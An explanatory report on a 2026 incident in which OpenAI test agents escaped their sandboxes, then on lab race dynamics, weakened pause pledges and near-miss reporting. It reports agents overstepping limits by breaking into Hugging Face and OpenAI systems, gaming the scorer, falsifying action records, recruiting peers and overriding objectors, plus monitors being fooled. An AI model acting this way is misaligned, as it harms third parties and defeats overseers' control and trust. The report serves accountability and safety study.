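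By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. This was the first known chance for staff to stop the work, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not say which team it was, whether the team could halt a training run, or whom the team told.

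Training continued during the delay and reinforced some of the behaviour that caused the July incident. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other computers. The on-call staff had identified the main elements of the problem but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

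OpenAI has not explained this advice. Staff may have expected agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers, and so did not clearly distinguish attacking the assigned program from attacking the lab. If so, the case resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, but too little has been published to confirm this explanation.

### The outage and the restart

The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic made the package server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents controlled the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. They also closed the route agents had used to become administrators, removed the shared password from new work and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI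 resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The restart was the best opportunity to prevent the break-in, because the tests had stopped and staff had proof that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. Staff fixed the weakness they had found, but the sandboxes still relied on a shared server that could reach the internet, and the research model had already learned to look for such routes.

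According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Diane Vaughan called similar conditions at NASA "structural secrecy." At OpenAI, the rebuild also wiped the messages from the server as a side effect. The company has not said who approved the restart.

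### The break-in

The repairs held for about two days. Agents tried to reach outside addresses on 6 July and failed, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July one of them succeeded. By that afternoon, agents had set up a new message board.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from that group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reconstructs what happened next. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking the assigned programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got each flag. They began looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the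 scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

The agents attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and the attack did not improve their scores.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in public data and posted them to the board. The next day, agents combined these keys with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and began running their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

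Some agents objected. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another paused because its task did not authorise it to harm Hugging Face, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But METR found that of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert to its staff during these days. OpenAI was not running its programs for monitoring models' reasoning on the tests, so no one at the company knew there was anything to stop.

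### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, while ExploitGym runs were still under way, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained full control of a group of research machines. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Some agents that used a different internal model regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

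The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its role. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until after someone notified the FBI.

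OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Four days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Safeguards that were missing from the tests

OpenAI had several safeguards that might have stopped the attack, but it did not apply them to these tests. After the incident, OpenAI estimated what the safeguards would have done.

| Safeguard used elsewhere at OpenAI | Status in the July tests | OpenAI's later estimate |
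|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Would have flagged high-risk outputs |
| Standard instructions and supporting software for products | Absent | Could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | Absent | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in the runs examined |
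| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Not running | The current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without restricting the model. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it had the technology.

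The estimates probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, then judged how well the improved monitoring would have caught that same incident. A monitor is likely to do worse on behaviour that nobody has seen before. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert correctly but let the run continue.

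### OpenAI's explanation and repairs

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to four patterns: the agents cheated to earn a higher score, persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. It also blames gaps in its safeguards, unknown flaws in the package server and its own weak response to early signs. The technical report says some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have".

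In response, OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment and now requires stronger sandboxes for risky code, with two separate layers of network controls. It also requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It has put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tests these measures.

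In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The most important organisational change is that when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also promises clearer rules about who must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It has published only an outline of these rules, although the decision to restart on 7 July was at least as damaging as the decision on 27 June. In August, the company was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

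### What outside investigators could examine

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

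They also found that the agents had organised themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed others as recruiters. The recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their runs to try risky experiments, which could ruin those agents' own tasks but give the others information. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though only in small trials. Their written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

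The investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no evidence that the assistants lied but could not rule it out. This is a possible common-cause failure, because the same flaw could affect both the attackers and the tools used to investigate them.

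METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the activity in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted the narrow dates and also covered what OpenAI had left out.

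OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR notes it. METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive findings.

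METR's account of what the agents did is strong evidence, because METR could read the agents' reasoning, trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, and count the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The account provides almost no evidence about the people involved. Under these terms, METR could not judge why staff had let the run continue in June.

### The employees' warnings

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They were worried about both measuring the models' capabilities and keeping them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September. In a passage reproduced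 in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said the company added no security measures in response. According to a summary published with the Times article, OpenAI's position is that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), relays more of the newspaper's reporting. Employees said OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

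The emails described a general weakness that OpenAI later confirmed when it admitted that its monitors had not covered the ExploitGym tests. They are also the only direct evidence so far that executives weighed monitoring against a release date and chose the date. But the published account does not show exactly which tests or monitors the employees had in mind, so we cannot tell whether the measures they wanted would have covered the run that led to the break-in.

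### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI then allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. California also accuses the company of ignoring signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the July attack, and of misleading the public about its safeguards.

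The state argues that this conduct broke its law on unfair competition and made OpenAI a public nuisance. It is asking for a court order against the practices, repayment of the money people and organisations lost, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The case is at an early stage, and no court has tested the allegations.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident, and mentioned its technical report and the independent one. It said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. There is some support for this, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. But OpenAI is also accused of ignoring its own warnings, and it could have done so even if other labs faced the same technical problem.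 The independent report does not settle that accusation, because OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside the investigators' remit.

The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each one was. Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, which gives some support to the allegation of incomplete disclosure. In one case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees learned their agents were responsible only after a safety group found the activity.

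### Security, misalignment or culture?

Poor security engineering explains how the agents got out. OpenAI isolated the sandboxes from one another and from the internet, but connected many of them to one server that could undo both kinds of isolation. The agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, which no company can repair in advance, but a company can limit what one compromised server gives access to. OpenAI did this after 20 July by removing the server, which it had chosen to patch instead two weeks earlier.

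Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to cheat, and many continued after writing that the attack was outside their task. Misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, explains this behaviour and why the agents looked for another route when one was closed. Better engineering would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. However, OpenAI has studied cheating by its models for a decade, and it ran these tests to find out how dangerous the models could be, so it needed to plan for dangerous behaviour.

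Neither explanation accounts for the six weeks between the first sighting of an escape and the break-in. Charles Perrow's theory fits the attack itself, which spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours, and the unexpected use of a package server as a message board. It fits the earlier period badly, because staff had weeks to think and did not use the opportunity to intervene. In July they showed that they could take the server offline within a day.

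This is the best evidence for an organisational failure, but such failures don't always come from a weak safety culture. The May team may have had no clear way to raise an alarm, and the on-call staff in June may have made an honest misjudgement. Better procedures could fix both problems. The case for a weak culture rests mainly on the employees' emails, the only published evidence that safety conflicted with another goal.

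The three explanations also depend on one another. Because staff did not stop training in May, the research model kept practising the behaviour that made it dangerous, using the shared server to do so. An earlier halt would have limited both the misalignment and the security risk. It is unclear whether schedule pressure prevented that halt, because OpenAI has not published what staff said to each other on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July.

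## How does competitive pressure affect safety decisions at AI labs?

When a lab delays a model to test it for longer, its business suffers immediately because customers try a competitor's product and rivals gain time to catch up. If the extra testing prevents an accident, nobody can see the benefit. A manager who isn't reckless may therefore still cut a week from the test schedule. The OpenAI executives who told two worried employees that tests had to keep up with the release date may have thought they were being sensible.

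### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

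Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The teams' safety levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the level that serves it best given what the others choose.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in 2 chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

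s × e / µ = 1/2, so s = µ / 2e = 0.5.

Both teams therefore give up half of the possible safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither gains anything by this, because each has the same even chance of winning as it would if both had been completely safe.

The result changes with what the teams know about each other. These figures come from the model's formulas for two teams with µ = 1:

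| What each team knows | Risk of disaster at e = 1 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Information about rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public and enmity between teams is at its maximum (e = 1), the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead, so a team that leads by 0.2 runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues thought at the time that real researchers knew very little about their own capability, since nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. Public leaderboards and frequent releases now show each lab roughly how close the others are.

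More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. In the model, five teams with no information and maximum enmity (e = 1) run an 80 per cent risk. The risk falls as the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (µ) rises. If µ is 2 instead of 1, two teams with no information take full precautions even at maximum enmity.

The percentages follow from invented values, so they cannot serve as a forecast. The model also assumes a single finish line, one decision about safety and a direct trade-off between safety and speed. Real labs release many AI systems and can learn from small failures. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. This is true of reliably following instructions, which customers pay for, but much less true of protection against a rare catastrophe.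 The model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and lost customers, which might make a company more careful. But it also assumes that every team suffers the full harm of a disaster, whereas a company might bear only a small part.

### Releases against a deadline

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a date that leaders had set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests found no catastrophic danger, and a week may have been enough for that model. But testers find it harder to report a bad result when the company has already planned to celebrate the launch.

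Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the week of the launch. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He was not a neutral witness, because he had been competing with other teams for resources and he joined Anthropic within weeks. However, chief executive Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

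In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. Automated tests and trials with a sample of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In its published review, the company called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The company did not blame a deadline, so the case is better evidence that a lab can give too little weight to doubts its staff cannot measure than that competitive pressure affects safety decisions.

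Ten days before that update, OpenAI had published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Because the company was releasing models more often, the framework relies on automated tests for every model it covers. Human experts add slower work periodically or when an internal committee requests it. The framework did not cover flattery, but the human testers had noticed something that the automated tests missed.

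xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety documentation that other leading labs usually publish at launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. xAI issued a short safety report on the model in August, along with a safety framework.

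The company has since updated that framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that nothing in it connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks outside experts to review the leading companies' practices. Its reviewers also found no data on how well xAI's models can do AI research. They had less information than before because, for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

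Testing before release can also come too late to protect the lab itself. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use. A launch deadline therefore affects only part of the risk, because the lab may already be using the model extensively before launch.

### Who can stop a release

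At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board committee could delay a release. CEO Sam Altman had been a member of that committee, but he left when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the board, became its chair. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on his departure from the committee and that the company's 2025 framework does not name the advisory group's members.

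The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the advisory group. This would make it harder for leadership to rush a release, but the group's members are OpenAI employees who depend on the same leadership for their jobs and budgets. NASA's internal safety office had a similar weakness before the Challenger accident. A veto would be more useful if its holders did not owe their positions to leadership.

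Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two people the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally learn of the decision after it has been made.

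As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve going ahead if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Competition makes this argument the most tempting excuse for going ahead, and the policy puts the strongest check on it.

Authority over releases is less clear at other labs. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. They found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that xAI's framework does not specify who decides.

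Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department used export controls, which do not depend on a lab's own framework or its executives' consent.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The policy that Anthropic first published in 2023 implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

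In its current policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

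The race model partly supports Anthropic's argument, because a team that takes full precautions on its own may let a less careful rival win. But every team in the model can make the same argument, and when they all act on it, they produce the dangerous outcome that each says it cannot prevent alone.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up:

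- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several labs are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is when competitive pressure against safety is strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to its executives at the time. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

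Some people who had relied on the old promise felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said so explicitly more than a dozen times. A safety framework can restrain a company only if people expect the company to follow it even when it becomes hard to keep, so changing the framework in this way also weakens the promises that replace it.

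In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a framework that makes its safeguards partly dependent on competitors' releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

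OpenAI's reason is that its precautions can do less good once a similar model is available elsewhere. This is sensible if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get. But the condition that OpenAI keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weak, because the rival has just released a dangerous model without adequate protection.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views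 matter for the grades the reviewers gave, but much less for their finding about pause promises, since anyone can compare the old and new policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said in 2026 that they would support a joint slowdown. The institute notes that these offers depend on many companies, including Chinese ones, stopping together on terms everyone can verify. No company has offered to go first, and none has defined what would start or end a pause. Armstrong and colleagues also recommended shared projects, efforts to build trust, and agreements between teams. Such an agreement would remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but only if each lab could check that the others were keeping to it.

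### When labs have slowed down

Labs sometimes accept a delay. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and later released a version with more safeguards to the public. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is a stronger test of whether labs will accept a delay, because the company's framework required it to act while competitors were free to continue.

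Early in August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework calls this level of ability Critical and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

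Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had put its largest planned run on hold and had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

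OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI seems to have used the four weeks well. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reported that, in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

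These events count against the claim that no lab can slow down unless its rivals do. They also show how little OpenAI had prepared. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI left the safeguards for the Critical level undefined and said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. When Astra reached it, OpenAI had to work out the requirements with a finished or nearly finished product waiting. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, under the new security rules.

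The timing also makes it hard to tell how much credit the framework deserves. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than a month before the first announcement about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in, but in its post it listed the incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent. Under public scrutiny, OpenAI had commercial reasons to slow down that it would not have had in June.

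A security failure can have serious consequences for a lab. OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays", and it now faces California's lawsuit. Experts told Forlini that the computing power alone for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Such consequences give a lab a reason to prevent failures that the public is likely to discover, but less reason to prevent a very rare disaster, because a lab can neglect that risk for years without facing any.

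OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company will have to keep paying for this after public attention fades, while a rival that monitors less can use that computing power for research.

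## Do AI labs notice and report their own errors and near misses?

A lab that cuts its monitoring to save computing power also learns less from its own mistakes. Serious accidents are too rare for an organisation to learn much from them. NASA, for example, flew 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before Challenger. Suppose a company has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, and has 50 near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) for every disaster. It would have a near miss every two years on average, and could fix the cause before anyone got hurt. These numbers are only illustrative, and the argument works only if near misses have the same causes as disasters and somebody notices and reports them.

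### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports and sometimes phone the person who sent one.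 They then remove identifying details, warn the FAA or the manufacturer about urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it still waives the penalty for a person who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

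Staff stop reporting mistakes when they are blamed for them. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Controllers reported 15 cases of aircraft coming too close to each other in the year before the change, and between 40 and 50 in the first year of the new system. The number probably rose because controllers were more willing to report, not because flying had become more dangerous. A rise in reports can therefore mean that an organisation is getting safer, and a company with no reports may have staff who are afraid to make them.

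### METR's search for incidents at four companies

AI has no equivalent of NASA's system. The closest thing to an industry-wide collection of near misses is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the evaluator METR published in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored agents.

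METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists sandbox escapes, agents giving themselves extra permissions, invented results and attempts to cover up evidence among them. METR rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. The incidents came from published documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They show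 what kinds of misbehaviour occur but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

According to the advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents worked autonomously, with broad permissions, on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

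METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become easier for agents within months.

The quality of monitoring was mixed. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes. This suggests that the same attacks would be very hard for current models, because a lab can read their reasoning. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise that it and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI. That exercise also uncovered new weaknesses.

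METR's reassuring conclusion assumes that a company is actively looking. OpenAI's agents needed little stealth to keep their message board going from May to July, because staff who saw it did not treat it as an emergency.

The terms of the project also limited what the public could learn. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether another company joined and then left. Companies could remove private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

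### Training errors that labs found late

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and labs read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out while still acting on them. Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid training on this reasoning, but both have accidentally trained on it.

In its risk assessment of the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

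The company had already had a warning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) The post estimates that somebody could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8 per cent of examples contained the fault, the chance of drawing none in 100 would be

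0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,000.

The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99 times in 100. This simple check is good at catching widespread mistakes, provided the person reading the examples knows what to look for.

One commenter doubted that the larger error did any harm, because it affected tasks such as office work and computer use, where the reward should depend on whether the model succeeded and not on its reasoning. Another replied that an AI grader that reads a plan to cheat will naturally mark it down. Anthropic says that some of the systems that saw the reasoning were AI models trained to judge answers, which gives the second view some support.

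The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then disclosed that AI graders had seen the reasoning of several of its released models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that OpenAI had built a tool to detect the problem and used it to scan past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the error affected 1.5 per cent of the training examples in question. The post had based its praise on the lack of a reported error, but OpenAI had not yet scanned those runs for one.

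OpenAI found no measurable damage to its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that the tests might miss a rare effect, such as a model learning not to mention a harmful goal it would otherwise have mentioned once in a thousand examples. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and added important information after Redwood criticized it.

A gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted even longer. The company revealed in its August risk report that its bioweapon filters had been missing from contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, says the gap went unnoticed for eleven months and led the company to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by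 the writer Zvi, lists further failures from the document, including training a production model directly on misaligned behaviour and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

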